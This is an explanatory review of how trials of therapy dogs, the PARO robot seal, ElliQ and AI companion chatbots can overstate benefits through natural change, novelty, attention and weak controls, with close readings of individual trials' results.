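# Novelty effects and weak controls in trials of therapy animals, social robots and AI companions

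## What do these trials test, and how can they mislead?

Therapy animals, social robots and AI companions offer company to people who are lonely, distressed or agitated. Hospitals and care homes use the animals and robots, often with older people and people with dementia. AI companions mostly reach people directly, through a phone or computer. Researchers have tested claims about the effects of all three on health and wellbeing in trials, many of them small and short. These trials share problems that have little to do with the type of companion.

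An animal-assisted intervention is a planned programme that brings a live animal into therapy, care or teaching, such as a dog visiting a ward with its handler. In *A pilot randomized controlled trial*, Gee, Townsend and colleagues (2025) sent therapy dogs to adults on a psychiatric ward in Virginia for 20 minutes a day over three days. Therapy dogs can vary a lot even within one trial, and the sixteen in this one ranged from a five-pound Maltese–poodle cross to a pair of 100-pound Labradors.

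Socially assistive technologies are robots or programs that help people through social interaction rather than physical work. The best-known robot of this kind is PARO, a baby seal from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 57 centimetres long and about two and a half kilograms in weight. It cannot crawl, but it moves its flippers, tilts its head, blinks and cries when someone strokes it or talks to it, and it learns the name its users give it. Its makers modelled it on animal-assisted therapy, and the US Food and Drug Administration certifies it as a medical device.

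An AI companion is a conversational AI system that people use for company or emotional support. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) names Replika as the most popular companion chatbot in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 4% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they had used a chatbot for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

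Some papers and programmes claim large benefits. *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia*, a paper on the robot PARO, lists better communication and less stress, depression, anxiety and pain among the robot's effects, but also says that evidence is lacking and that observers may have been biased. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person did. In 2022, New York State began giving residents ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people. The acting director of the state's Office for the Aging said the programme cut loneliness by 95%, according to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023).

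### Why improvement alone proves little

The 95% figure came from 107 people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days, with no comparison group. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, repeat the number without explaining whether 95% of users felt less lonely or loneliness scores fell by 95%. In the wider programme, the robot itself asked users the survey questions. Broadbent and colleagues, some of whom work for ElliQ's maker, rightly call for randomised trials.

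Lonely people who get a robot may feel better a month later because their grief has eased, a daughter has started visiting, or winter has ended. Change that would have happened without the robot is called natural change.

One part of natural change is purely statistical and easy to miss. Scores for loneliness, pain or mood go up and down, and people tend to seek help, or qualify for a trial, when theirs are bad. The next score will then usually be closer to their normal level even if nobody does anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the average score in a population is stable and two measurements of the same people correlate at *r*, then

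expected second score = average + *r* × (first score − average).

Suppose the average on a loneliness scale is 40, the correlation between first and second scores (*r*) is 0.7, and a trial admits someone who scores 60. Their expected second score is 54, a six-point improvement even if the treatment does nothing. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* makes the same point about arthritis trials: the more pain researchers require at entry, the more scores will later fall without any treatment effect. Companies can profit from this without being dishonest. *Digital health tools and point solutions* describes a heart-disease programme that enrols people who had a heart attack last year, finds that their care costs less this year, and takes credit for the difference.

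A randomised trial deals with natural change by assigning people to groups by chance. With enough people, the groups should contain similar numbers of the recently bereaved, the habitually gloomy and those already recovering, so natural change should be about equal in each. Any difference between the groups at the end must then come from what the researchers did differently to them, or from luck. The control condition is whatever the comparison group receives.

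Recent robot research includes both uncontrolled and controlled studies. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a pilot with no control group, in which 15 older adults grew less lonely after repeated sessions with a robot called LOVOT. It also describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot, in which loneliness changed differently in the two groups. Only the second study can provide evidence about the robot's contribution, and even in that study the robot came with several other things.

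A randomised trial can also mislead if researchers compare each group with its own starting point instead of comparing the groups with each other. They may find a statistically significant change (one larger than chance would usually produce) in the treated group and none in the control group, and conclude that the treatment worked. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, show that this method can find a difference between groups where none exists. If two groups truly improve by the same amount, and each has an even chance of reaching significance, then half the time one will reach it and the other won't (½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½). A direct comparison of the groups would give a false positive one time in twenty. With three groups, the error rate from comparing each with its own baseline can reach 75%.

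Inoue and colleagues compared residents of dementia homes who had PARO for an hour once a week with residents who had it three times a week. Symptom severity fell significantly from baseline in the three-times group but not in the once-a-week group. The researchers also compared the two groups directly, which is the right test, and found no significant difference.

### What an observed improvement contains

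Natural change is only one ingredient. Company products come with others.

- **Attention** is the time, contact and routine that arrive with the product. A dog brings a friendly handler. A robot brings a researcher who sets it up and asks how things are going.
- **Expectation** is the effect of believing that something will help.
- **Novelty** is the part of a response that comes from a thing being new, and it fades as the thing becomes familiar.
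- **Rating bias** changes the score and leaves the person as they were. A participant gives the answer that seems polite, or a care worker who likes the robot sees a calmer resident.

What remains is the specific effect, the benefit that the ingredient under test causes beyond all of these. If it outlives the novelty, it is a lasting specific effect. The parts can be set out as a sum:

**observed improvement = natural change + attention + expectation + novelty + rating bias + lasting specific effect**

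Subtracting the control group's improvement from the treated group's cancels the effects the two groups had in common and leaves all the others, whether or not the researchers were interested in them.

*Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) applies this subtraction to pooled data from 37 trials with 2,900 patients. Each trial had a treatment group, a placebo group and an untreated group. The treatments were mostly psychological or physical, such as hypnosis and acupuncture. Measured in standard deviations (the usual spread of scores between people), untreated patients improved by 0.24, placebo patients by 0.44 and treated patients by 1.01. Natural change, which here includes regression to the mean, therefore accounts for 0.24, the placebo adds 0.20, and the treatment adds the remaining 0.57. A clinician who saw only the treated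 patients and attributed all their improvement to the treatment would have estimated its effect at nearly twice its actual size.

Even the 0.57 is probably too high. Krogsbøll and colleagues suspect that poor blinding inflated it, meaning that participants, staff or raters may have known who received what. Patients who know they are getting nothing may also feel deprived and report worse scores, which makes every other group look better by comparison. None of the 37 trials was about loneliness, so the proportions can't be applied to robots and chatbots. In the three depression trials, though, about a third of the improvement came without any treatment.

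Adding the parts together is a simplification. In *Contextual effects*, Saueressig, Pedder and colleagues (2024) split treatment effects in a similar way and recommend keeping the simple sum until there is real evidence against it and the error would spoil the analysis. *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* argues that such evidence exists. Reviews of ulcer, depression and pain treatments have found larger drug effects in trials where the placebo response was smaller, and when the placebo response is very large, there is no room for a drug to do better. Similarly, a daily phone call from a researcher could easily relieve most of someone's loneliness, leaving little for a robot to improve. The sum is therefore best used as a checklist of rival explanations, since its estimates of the size of each part may be inaccurate.

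Each part calls for a different precaution, and most of the precautions have a catch.

| Part of the improvement | Design feature that removes it | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| Natural change, including regression to the mean | Random assignment to a comparison group, measured on the same days | Small groups can still differ by luck |
| Attention | A control activity with the same time, contact and routine | Warmth is hard to match |
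| Expectation | Participants who expect as much from the control activity | Everyone can see a dog |
| Novelty | A control activity that is equally new, or measurement after the newness has gone | Long trials lose people |
| Rating bias | Raters who do not know who received what | No help when participants rate themselves |
| Lasting specific effect | Nothing: this is what should be left | |

Wagner, Grob and Hediger (2022), in *Specific and Non-specific Factors of Animal-Assisted Interventions Considered in Research*, treat a factor as specific when the treated group has it and the control group does not, so the animal can be specific in one study and non-specific in another. They point out that an animal visit combines a novel situation, a therapist's attention, physical contact and sometimes a change of scene. A trial that compares such a visit with usual care, meaning the care patients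 would have had without the trial, tests the whole combination. *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing*, a review of animals in care homes, includes a trial in which residents who received dog visits were less lonely than residents who received none, but visits from a robotic dog worked just as well. Something about the visits helped, but a reader who saw only the results for the live dog and the unvisited residents would probably have misjudged what it was.

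### Reading the numbers

Trials in this field use many different scales, and an **effect size** puts their results on a common one. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. Saueressig and colleagues write that an effect of 0.28 comes to five or six points on a 100-point pain scale, which the average patient would be unlikely to notice. If the standard deviation on the loneliness scale above is 10, the six-point fall from regression to the mean is an effect of 0.6, which an uncontrolled study could report as a respectable result.

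A **confidence interval** is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a trial many times, 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. In the comparison of three weekly PARO sessions with one, symptom severity differed by 1.98 points in favour of more sessions, with an interval from 4.10 points better to 0.15 points worse. That range includes zero, so the trial could not rule out that the extra sessions made no difference. An interval that includes zero does not show that a treatment fails, though. The pandemic stopped this trial at 92 of a planned 147 people, and a larger trial might have given a clearer answer. For the burden care workers felt, the interval ran from 6.26 to 0.32 points better, which excludes zero. The scores also came from questionnaires that care workers filled in, and staff at the same facilities carried PARO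 in and out of the room.

**Intention-to-treat analysis** keeps everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, including people who gave up on the treatment. If a trial leaves out the people who quit because they disliked the robot, the robot looks better. Inoue and colleagues analysed 85 of their 92 participants and left out seven who stopped, which is a modest loss. Customer surveys lose more people. Of the 278 ElliQ users whom the programmes approached, 173 answered, and they had used the robot on more days than those who did not. Intention-to-treat analysis also cannot replace missing answers. Gee and colleagues used it, but so few of their patients replied after one month and six months that the team could not use the replies.

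**Cluster randomisation** assigns whole groups, such as care homes, instead of individuals. This is sensible for a robot on a common-room table, because a control group living in the same home could hardly ignore it. But residents of one home share staff, food and routines, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated people. The usual correction divides the number of participants by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of people per cluster and ICC measures how alike they are. The PARO trial had six homes with about 14 people each. If the ICC were as low as 0.05, its 85 participants would provide as much information as about 52 unrelated people.

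With only six homes, chance can also produce quite different groups. The once-a-week group began with an average severity score of 8.53, and the three-times group with 5.44. Staff had recorded Alzheimer's disease for 19 of 53 people in the once-a-week group and 23 of 32 in the three-times group. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and care level and got similar results, but adjustment is a poor substitute for starting with similar groups.

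### Enjoying it, feeling better, being better off

People can misinterpret even a well-run trial because three claims are easy to confuse: that people enjoy a companion, that they feel better while they are with it, and that they are better off months later.

Engagement covers how much people look at, talk to, use or like a product, so it includes enjoyment. Broadbent and colleagues report that ElliQ users in New York interacted with their robots about 30 times a day. Use matters because a companion that nobody uses cannot help anyone. But heavy use shows that a product holds attention, as slot machines also do, not that it improves health.

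Feeling better in the moment is a real outcome and fairly easy to measure. Of the ElliQ users who answered the survey, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, but this doesn't show whether they felt less lonely at other times. Gee and colleagues randomised 60 patients, 20 to each group, to a dog with its handler, the handler alone, or usual care, and measured loneliness just before and just after each session. Loneliness fell most in the dog group, but on one of the two scales it also fell significantly in both other groups, including the patients who received no visit.

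Durable benefit is an improvement that persists after the novelty wears off and, ideally, after the product is gone. Patients completed a longer questionnaire the day before the visits began and the day after they ended, and the three groups' changes did not differ significantly. Gee and colleagues call the effects "immediate and fleeting". They found a larger drop among patients who had dogs at home, but that analysis included only 21 people, seven to a group, and they describe it as exploratory.

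The evidence for chatbots so far shows the same pattern. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, loneliness fell most on the first day of a week of use. Novelty would produce that result, but so would an immediate and lasting benefit, and a week is too short to tell them apart.

Short-term relief can also be followed by long-term harm. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), drawing on earlier research, notes that AI companions can ease loneliness in the moment, but that heavy and emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and make loneliness worse, particularly for people with little support. A trial that measured only mood after each session would miss this harm, because someone could feel better after every conversation and still have fewer friends by the end of the year.

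Temporary relief still has value, such as an hour of calm on a psychiatric ward. For a person with advanced dementia, it may be the most that anyone can offer. Gee and colleagues also argue that brief improvements give lonely people a chance to practise being with others, which could help them later. That hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it would require the one-month and six-month answers that their trial was unable to collect.

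## Is it the animal that helps in animal-assisted therapy?

A patient who feels better after a visit from a therapy dog may be responding to the handler, the touch or the break in routine rather than to the dog. The neuroscientist Lori Marino asked in her 2012 paper *Construct Validity of Animal-Assisted Therapy and Activities* whether researchers had shown that the animal itself produced the benefit.

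Construct validity is the match between what a study claims to test and what it actually tests. A large, well-randomised trial can show convincingly that dog visits help and still have poor construct validity, if the researchers credit the dog with a benefit that came from the handler. Marino reviewed two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) and 28 single studies for evidence that a live animal was necessary, as opposed to some other new and stimulating thing. She judged the benefits "moderate and broad at best" and the research not yet rigorous enough to settle the question.

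In a review of research on animals and distress, *Effects of Interactions With Animals On Human Psychological Distress*, Crossman (2017) estimated a small-to-medium benefit but could not say whether the animals accounted for it. Animal therapy always needs a human handler, so the handler's friendliness could explain some or all of the effect, as Jarrett (2016) notes in an account of the review, *The evidence for the psychological benefits of animals is surprisingly weak*. Crossman also asked, in MinnPost, whether "any engaging and rewarding activity" would do as well. She suggested testing people with their own pets, which would remove the handler and most of the novelty, though pet owners are not a random sample of people.

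### What 172 controlled studies compared

Wagner and colleagues searched twelve databases up to January 2022 to find out which parts of a visit researchers had isolated. They kept 172 studies in which the research team gave the comparison group something to do. They excluded every study that compared animal visits with usual care or a waiting list, so these 172 are the better-controlled part of the field.

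In 152 of the studies (88%), the treated group met a live animal and the control group did not. These researchers were in effect treating the animal as the active ingredient. Both groups had some kind of therapy in 64 studies and some contact with other people in 57, though this contact could be group sports as well as conversation with a visitor. Only 20 studies gave the control group a plush or toy animal.

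Wagner and colleagues count three studies that controlled for novelty, which is generous because only Mueller and colleagues said that they had done so, using a stuffed toy. The reviewers inferred the same aim in the studies by Branson and by Germone because the control groups received "novel" toys. None of the 172 studies explicitly controlled for placebo effects such as expectation. A study of group therapy for sexually abused children came closest. Some children met the therapy dog and heard stories about it, while others only met the dog. The stories may have changed what the children expected, but the researchers did not add them for that reason.

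The counts are rough, because many of the original papers described their procedures badly. Wagner and colleagues sometimes could not tell whether participants had ridden the horses they worked with. The theories were often vague as well. Fifty-six studies attributed the benefits of interacting with animals to "human–animal interaction", and 29 gave no specific explanation.

Their remedy is the component study. A dismantling study compares the full treatment with a version that lacks one part, and an additive study compares a standard treatment with and without an added part. For example, a trial can compare patients who do physiotherapy with a dog to patients who do the same physiotherapy without one.

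### Taking away the dog, or the handler

The trial on the Virginia psychiatric ward is a component study that compared a dog and handler with the handler alone and with usual care. Besides loneliness, the team measured mood, anxiety and depression. *A Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial Examining the Impact of Therapy Dog Visitation* (Gee, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports those results separately.

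Patients rated their mood on a row of five faces before and after each 20-minute session. Mood improved more with the dog than with usual care (an effect size of 0.77) or with the handler alone (0.53). The difference between the dog and the handler is described in one place as non-significant, but the interval reported beside it, 0.23 to 0.98 points, excludes zero. The evidence on anxiety is weaker. An overall test found that the three groups changed differently, but the reported intervals comparing the dog with the handler and with usual care both include no difference.

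Over the three days the order changed, and mood improved more among patients who saw the handler alone than among those who also saw the dog, by an effect size of 0.52. The team measured depression on a 30-point scale the day before the visits began and the day after they ended. It fell about ten points further in the dog group than under usual care, but the dog and handler-only groups differed by only 0.20 points. The interval for that difference, −5.42 to 5.82, is wide enough that either could still have a useful advantage. Anxiety over the same five days fell about equally in all three groups.

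The loneliness results also changed with the time span. Loneliness on a six-question scale fell most in the dog group over the three days, but a single 0-to-100 rating of "I feel lonely" fell significantly only among patients who saw the handler alone. Gee and colleagues suggest this is because those patients had the handler's full attention, while patients in the dog group shared it with the dog.

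According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, there may be something "unique and beneficial" about the dog. The results support that for the 20 minutes of the visit, but over several days, visits from a friendly person without a dog did at least as well on depression and better on mood. Gee and colleagues suggest that the dog's effect is immediate and the handler's builds up. Another possibility is that patients who had hoped for a dog were disappointed at first and their mood recovered over the course of the visits, which would look like a cumulative benefit from the handler.

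An earlier trial by the same team provides some evidence of disappointment. In *A Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial to Examine the Impact of a Therapy*, Gee, Townsend and colleagues (2025) assigned 44 hospital patients aged 59 and over to the same three conditions. Patients learned during the consent process that they had a one-in-three chance of seeing a dog. Two patients in a control condition dropped out because they did not get a dog, and nobody dropped out to avoid the dog.

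In that trial, mood rose 0.30 points more with the dog and handler than with usual care, and 0.18 points more than with the handler alone. At face value, the dog contributed 0.18 points and the handler 0.12. But the team used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The *p*-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the conditions worked equally well, was 0.034 for the dog and handler against usual care. A two-tailed test would double that to 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For the dog and handler against the handler alone, even the one-tailed *p*-value was 0.144.

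The paper nevertheless concludes that the dog adds value beyond the handler, because the dog group differed from usual care and the handler group did not. This is similar to the error that Bland and Altman describe, and a direct comparison of the dog and handler groups did not show a difference in mood. The best evidence that the dog helped was that the odds of scoring above the usual cut-off for anxiety fell significantly only in the dog group, although average anxiety scores did not differ between groups. None of the gains lasted to the day after the visits ended, or to the follow-ups at one month and six months, when only 23 and 19 patients respectively were still answering.

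Students at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh responded quite differently. In *The Effect of Dog-Assisted Intervention on Student Well-Being, Mood, and Anxiety*, Grajfoner, Harte and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 132 students to spend 20 minutes with dogs and their handlers, with dogs whose handlers answered no questions after introducing themselves, or with the handlers alone. The table gives the average change in each group.

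| Condition | Students | Mood | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and handler | 45 | +2.62 | +2.36 | −13.73 |
| Dog, silent handler | 41 | +4.15 | +1.78 | −12.98 |
| Handler alone | 46 | −0.26 | −0.94 | −2.02 |

The falls in anxiety are very large for a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, and the handlers alone had almost no effect. This is the clearest result in favour of the animal among these trials. The further claim that a talking handler spoils the dog's effect on mood is less well supported. Mood rose significantly more with the dog and a silent handler than with the handler alone, while the group with the dog and a talking handler fell in between and did not differ significantly from the handler-only group. The claim again relies heavily on which comparisons reached significance.

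The handler-only session was also a poor match for a dog visit. The students sat around a stranger in groups of about six, after learning that they would not see the dogs until afterwards. Grajfoner and colleagues argue that disappointment probably did not affect the results because the groups had similar scores at the start. But the students filled in the first questionnaires before they learned their group, so those scores could not have reflected any disappointment. On the psychiatric ward, each patient had the handler to themselves on up to three days. That may be why a handler alone helped there but not in Edinburgh.

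The more recent *Impact of Interactions with a Puppy and Handler Versus a Handler Alone* used a crossover design, in which every participant gets both conditions and serves as their own comparison. It reports that students felt less stressed after 20 minutes with a puppy and its handler, whichever visit came first. Students who met the puppy first also felt more energetic, and still did when the handler came back without it. A lasting effect would be encouraging, but the carryover from the first visit to the second also makes the two conditions harder to compare.

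### Touch, fur and newness

If the dog does add something, the next step is to find out which part of the interaction helps. Wagner and colleagues found 22 studies that treated physical contact as a separate ingredient. In *Brief Unstructured Interaction with a Dog Reduces Distress*, Crossman, Kazdin and Knudson (2015) tested this with 67 students and medical residents. Some could stroke the dog, some could only look at it, and some had no contact with it at all. Interacting with the dog reduced anxiety. Keeping the same dog in the room improves on comparing a dog with nothing, but people who can only watch a dog that others get to pet have reason to feel left out.

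The same visit may also affect people differently. *Clinical depression moderates effects of animal-assisted stress prevention program* (2019) reports on 192 students randomly assigned to conditions that included petting cats and dogs in small groups and observing. As the title indicates, the students' responses depended on whether they were clinically depressed.

Touch is not always necessary for a physical response. *Animal-Assisted Interventions Improve Mental, But Not Cognitive or Physiological Health Outcomes*, a meta-analysis of trials with university students, includes an experiment by Polheber and Matchock with 48 participants. Those who had a dog present without a planned interaction had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than those who were with a person or alone, but they did not feel less anxious. Across the whole meta-analysis, however, animal visits improved students'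 mental health measures but not their physiological or cognitive ones. This pattern is roughly consistent with expectation and politeness explaining part of the benefit, since people can adjust an answer on a mood scale more easily than their heart rate. It is also consistent with a pleasant 20 minutes improving mood and doing little else.

Toy animals used as controls can match a live animal's fur and novelty. *Effects of Animal-assisted Activities on Biobehavioral Stress Responses in Hospitalized Children* (Branson, Boss and colleagues, 2017) compared a live dog with a plush dog in 48 children, measuring anxiety, positive and negative feelings, cortisol and a marker of inflammation in saliva. The changes favoured the live dog, but the effect was small, and the team called for larger trials. The children liked pets a lot, but how much they liked them was unrelated to how much they improved.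 Germone and colleagues, who also used new toys as the control, had a more positive result, with animal sessions improving social behaviour in young psychiatric inpatients with autism.

A toy is an awkward control because it resembles a live animal in several ways at once but not in others. Wagner and colleagues note that a stuffed animal can stand in for the feel of fur, for the novelty or for a source of comfort. If a live dog works better than the toy, the trial can't show which of the dog's other features made the difference. And if a researcher hands over the toy and leaves, while the dog comes with a talkative handler, the trial again has the problem that Crossman described. In a fair comparison, the same visitor would come for the same length of time with a toy instead of the dog.

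Robotic dogs can be a closer match for live dogs, since they respond to people and are at least as new. In the care-home trial described earlier, visits from a robotic dog relieved loneliness as much as visits from a live one. This suggests that the animal doesn't have to be alive to help, but it can't show whether the dog and the robot shared an active ingredient, such as something to care for, or merely brought a visitor and an event to a dull week.

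### What the reviews conclude

Meta-analyses of animal-assisted therapy are hard to interpret because of the comparison groups in the studies they pool. Gee and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Waite and colleagues that found large effects on outcomes such as anxiety, but the animals may only have been better than no treatment, and no better than other social activities. *Current Status of Animal-Assisted Interventions in Scientific Literature* (López-Cepero, 2020) attributes part of the problem to reviewers who mix studies with different kinds of control group. One meta-analysis combined five studies that gave the control group nothing with two that gave it the same treatment without the animal, so the average measures neither the effect of the whole treatment nor the effect of adding the animal.

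In dementia research, the conclusions can change from one meta-analysis to the next. López-Cepero contrasts two recent ones. One, on dogs and older people with dementia, found a slight improvement in apathy but no effect on depression, agitation, quality of life, cognition or daily activities. The other found that animals helped with depression and agitation, but not with well-being, cognition or daily activities.

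The most thorough recent review, *Dog-assisted interventions for children and adults with mental health or neurodevelopmental conditions* (Shoesmith, Hall and colleagues, 2026), covers only dogs. It includes 29 randomised trials, 11 of them in dementia. The trials were too different to pool, so the reviewers counted how many favoured the dogs: 8 of 14 for social skills, 5 of 10 for the severity of symptoms, 6 of 14 for depression and 2 of 6 for agitation. They rated only five trials as high quality overall, and that rating does not include whether participants and staff knew who had the dog. Both high-quality trials that measured social skills favoured the dogs. The one that measured depression did not, and no high-quality trial measured agitation. No trial followed people for more than three months.

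Counting trials in this way ignores the size of each effect, and many of these trials were so small that they could easily have missed a real effect. The counts are more informative when the trials are sorted by their comparison groups, which Shoesmith and colleagues list. Seven of the depression trials compared dogs with usual care, and four of them favoured the dogs. Another four gave the comparison group the same activity without a dog, or a different activity such as relaxation, and only one of those favoured the dogs. Two did not describe their control groups properly, and one never reported its depression scores. Both of the trials that found less agitation compared dogs with usual care.

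The results for social skills do not follow this pattern. Five of the eight trials with an active comparison group favoured the dogs, compared with two of the four that used usual care or a waiting list. (The reviewers count eight positive papers, but two of them come from a single trial.) These numbers are so small that a couple of new trials could overturn them. But they suggest that the benefit for depression comes largely from company and activity, while a dog may add something when the aim is to get people to interact. This is plausible because a dog gives strangers something to talk about, and many of the social-skills trials were with children with autism or attention problems, who find talking to strangers difficult.

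### The case for offering the whole visit

One reply to Marino and Crossman from researchers who run these programmes is that some of the controls their critics want are impossible. Gee and colleagues say that blinding cannot work in such a trial because everyone can see whether there is a dog. Shoesmith and colleagues judged 28 of the 29 trials they reviewed to be at high risk of bias for this reason.

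The twenty-ninth trial randomised whole psychiatric rehabilitation institutions, and patients at the control institutions watched animal documentaries. Patients could see what they were getting but didn't know that people elsewhere were getting something else, so they had less reason to feel they had been given the worse treatment. Blinding the people who score the outcomes is easier, and 15 of the 29 trials did it. The objection that a dog can't be hidden is therefore correct, but it excuses much less than researchers sometimes suggest.

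The other reply is that a hospital doesn't need to know which part of a visit works before offering it. Patients enjoy the visits, which cost little and make a bad week better, so it would be odd to withhold them until scientists have separated the effect of the animal from that of the conversation. Volunteers can do the visiting, and one university programme that MinnPost describes served 417 students in six 90-minute sessions, about 46 an hour. Gee and colleagues add that even a temporary lift may help hospital patients to follow their treatment.

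A dog visit involves a patient, a handler, an animal and a place, all of which affect one another. Shoesmith and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how and for whom the whole arrangement works, as well as whether it does. If patients open up to the handler because the dog is there, the handler's effect and the dog's effect can't be added together, and a trial that subtracts one from the other will give wrong estimates of both. Some studies have also linked animals to better attendance at group therapy. Better attendance is useful even if the dog adds nothing to the therapy itself, but a trial that begins once everyone is in the room won't measure it.

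This is a good reason to offer visits if the alternative is nothing, but it is less help to a manager who already has volunteers and must decide whether to recruit some with dogs. López-Cepero notes that adding an animal to a programme raises its cost, because someone has to train, transport and look after the animal. Animals can also distract people from the therapy. Shoesmith and colleagues found that only four of the 33 papers reported harms or unintended effects adequately. The effects they reported included patients being frightened of the dog and patients behaving in ways that put the dog's welfare at risk. The relevant comparison for the manager is between a dog with its handler and the handler alone, and on current evidence the dog's advantage is clearest while it is in the room.

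Evidence that the whole visit helps is even weaker as support for replacing part of it. Using a robot or program that copies the animal but leaves out the handler assumes that the animal was the part that worked. Designers of such machines have at least one advantage over dog handlers in testing this assumption, because they can switch off the machine's responses and leave everything else the same.

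## Does a robot seal do more than a plush toy?

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports this test with PARO in 415 people with dementia at 28 Australian care facilities. Some residents got a working PARO, some got the same seal with its robotics disabled, and the rest got usual care. Wendy Moyle, a nursing researcher at Griffith University in Queensland, led the trial, which was the largest of PARO up to that time.

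The team randomised whole facilities, nine to PARO (138 residents), ten to the disabled seal (140) and nine to usual care (137). Residents with a disabled seal were therefore unlikely to see a working one, so they had less reason to be disappointed than hospital patients who knew they had missed the dog.

Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant handed the resident a seal, recited a standard introduction, and came back 15 minutes later to collect it. In earlier trials, including the Danish one in which Thodberg and colleagues brought residents a dog, a robot seal or a toy cat, a person always led the interaction. Nobody did in this trial, though an assistant sat nearby with a small camera on filming days. Residents took part in about 25 of the 30 sessions on average.

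The disabled seal had PARO's weight, fur and face, and the same person brought it and used the same words. It could not move its flippers, open its eyes, cry or respond to touch, so any difference between the two seal groups should come from the robotics. The difference between the disabled seal and usual care shows the effect of a soft object and a brief visit.

The assistants filmed each resident for half an hour at baseline and in weeks 1, 5, 10 and 15. In the seal groups, the film covered the 15 minutes before a session and the 15-minute session. Coders timed how long residents showed pleasure, anger, anxiety, sadness, a neutral expression or agitation, and how much they looked at, talked to and handled the seal. The score was the time during the session minus the time before it. The team describes the coders as masked, which is debatable when the seal is visible on film. Care staff separately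 rated each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks on the 14-item short form of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory.

### The results, week by week

In the main analysis, PARO beat usual care by small margins on pleasure (*d* = 0.20) and filmed agitation (*d* = 0.12), but it did not beat the toy on any emotion or on agitation. Residents looked at PARO much more than at the toy (*d* = 0.61) and talked to it somewhat more (*d* = 0.29). They did not handle it significantly more, or use it more to interact with other people.

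The table shows how the differences changed over time. Moyle and colleagues published effect sizes only for statistically significant differences. The effect sizes in brackets are calculated from their average differences and standard deviations. A positive number means the condition listed first did better.

| Outcome and comparison | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 | Week 15, no seals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
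| Pleasure, PARO vs usual care | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.35 | (−0.13) |
| Pleasure, PARO vs toy | 0.59 | (0.16) | (0.19) | (0.18) |
| Pleasure, toy vs usual care | 0.24 | (0.29) | (0.17) | −0.25 |
| Looking at the seal, PARO vs toy | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.68 | not measured |
| Talking to the seal, PARO vs toy | (0.28) | (0.17) | 0.30 | not measured |
| Less filmed agitation, PARO vs usual care | 0.24 | (0.10) | 0.31 | (−0.12) |
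| Less filmed agitation, PARO vs toy | (0.06) | (−0.09) | (0.06) | (0.03) |

PARO's advantage over usual care in pleasure was large in week 1 and less than half that size by week 10. Its advantage over the toy was significant only in week 1. Some of that advantage disappeared because pleasure with the toy rose between weeks 1 and 5. PARO may have kept a small advantage of under 0.2, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

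The week-10 effects of 0.35 and 0.31 are larger than the 0.20 and 0.12 in the main analysis, although both sets describe the same comparisons after ten weeks. The main analysis seems to average in a measurement from before the treatment started, which roughly halves the effect. The PARO group scored 0.04 points higher than the usual-care group on pleasure at baseline, before anyone had a seal, and 2.19 points higher at week 10. The main analysis reports a difference of 1.12, which is the average of the two. For filmed agitation, the differences of 0.60 and 6.05 average to the published 3.33.

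The same averaging also exaggerates the toy's effect. In the main analysis, the toy's only significant advantage over usual care was that residents spent less time with a neutral expression, a difference of 3.58 points. But the difference was already 3.64 points at baseline and was 3.53 at week 10, so the toy apparently changed nothing.

This weakens one of the team's practical conclusions, that care homes with little money could use a soft toy effectively. The toy, a disabled PARO, did almost as well as the working one on many measures, but it did not clearly beat usual care. Based on the average differences at week 10, the toy produced about 80% of PARO's effect on agitation measured from video and 45% of its effect on pleasure. These percentages are very rough because the confidence intervals are wide.

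The weekly analysis also involved 108 comparisons, of which 19 were significant. About five would have been significant by chance if nothing had worked. The results for looking at the seal and for early pleasure are far too strong to be luck, but isolated results, such as the toy group's lower sadness in week 5, might well be due to chance.

Moyle and colleagues also found more anger in the PARO group than under usual care in weeks 1 and 5 (*d* = 0.20 and 0.26). Their review of the films found that it came from a small group of residents and was not aimed at the seal. Some were annoyed that PARO had interrupted them or that other residents kept handling it, and some were upset when the assistant took it away. They say this may be an adverse effect of PARO.

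### Attention and pleasure

Residents looked at PARO more than at the plush toy, and the gap was slightly larger in week 10 than in week 1. Over the same period, the pleasure they showed with PARO fell by more than half. Measuring only how much residents looked at the seal would have missed this decline, so a lead in engagement does not establish a lead in mood.

This could happen because people in a quiet lounge will look at something that moves and cries, whether or not they enjoy it. *Effect of an interactive therapeutic robotic animal on engagement, mood states, agitation* (2014), the trial's entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry (ANZCTR), states that PARO will cry if it does not get enough attention. Looking declined in both groups, by about a quarter with PARO and by 40% with the toy, but the gap between them persisted.

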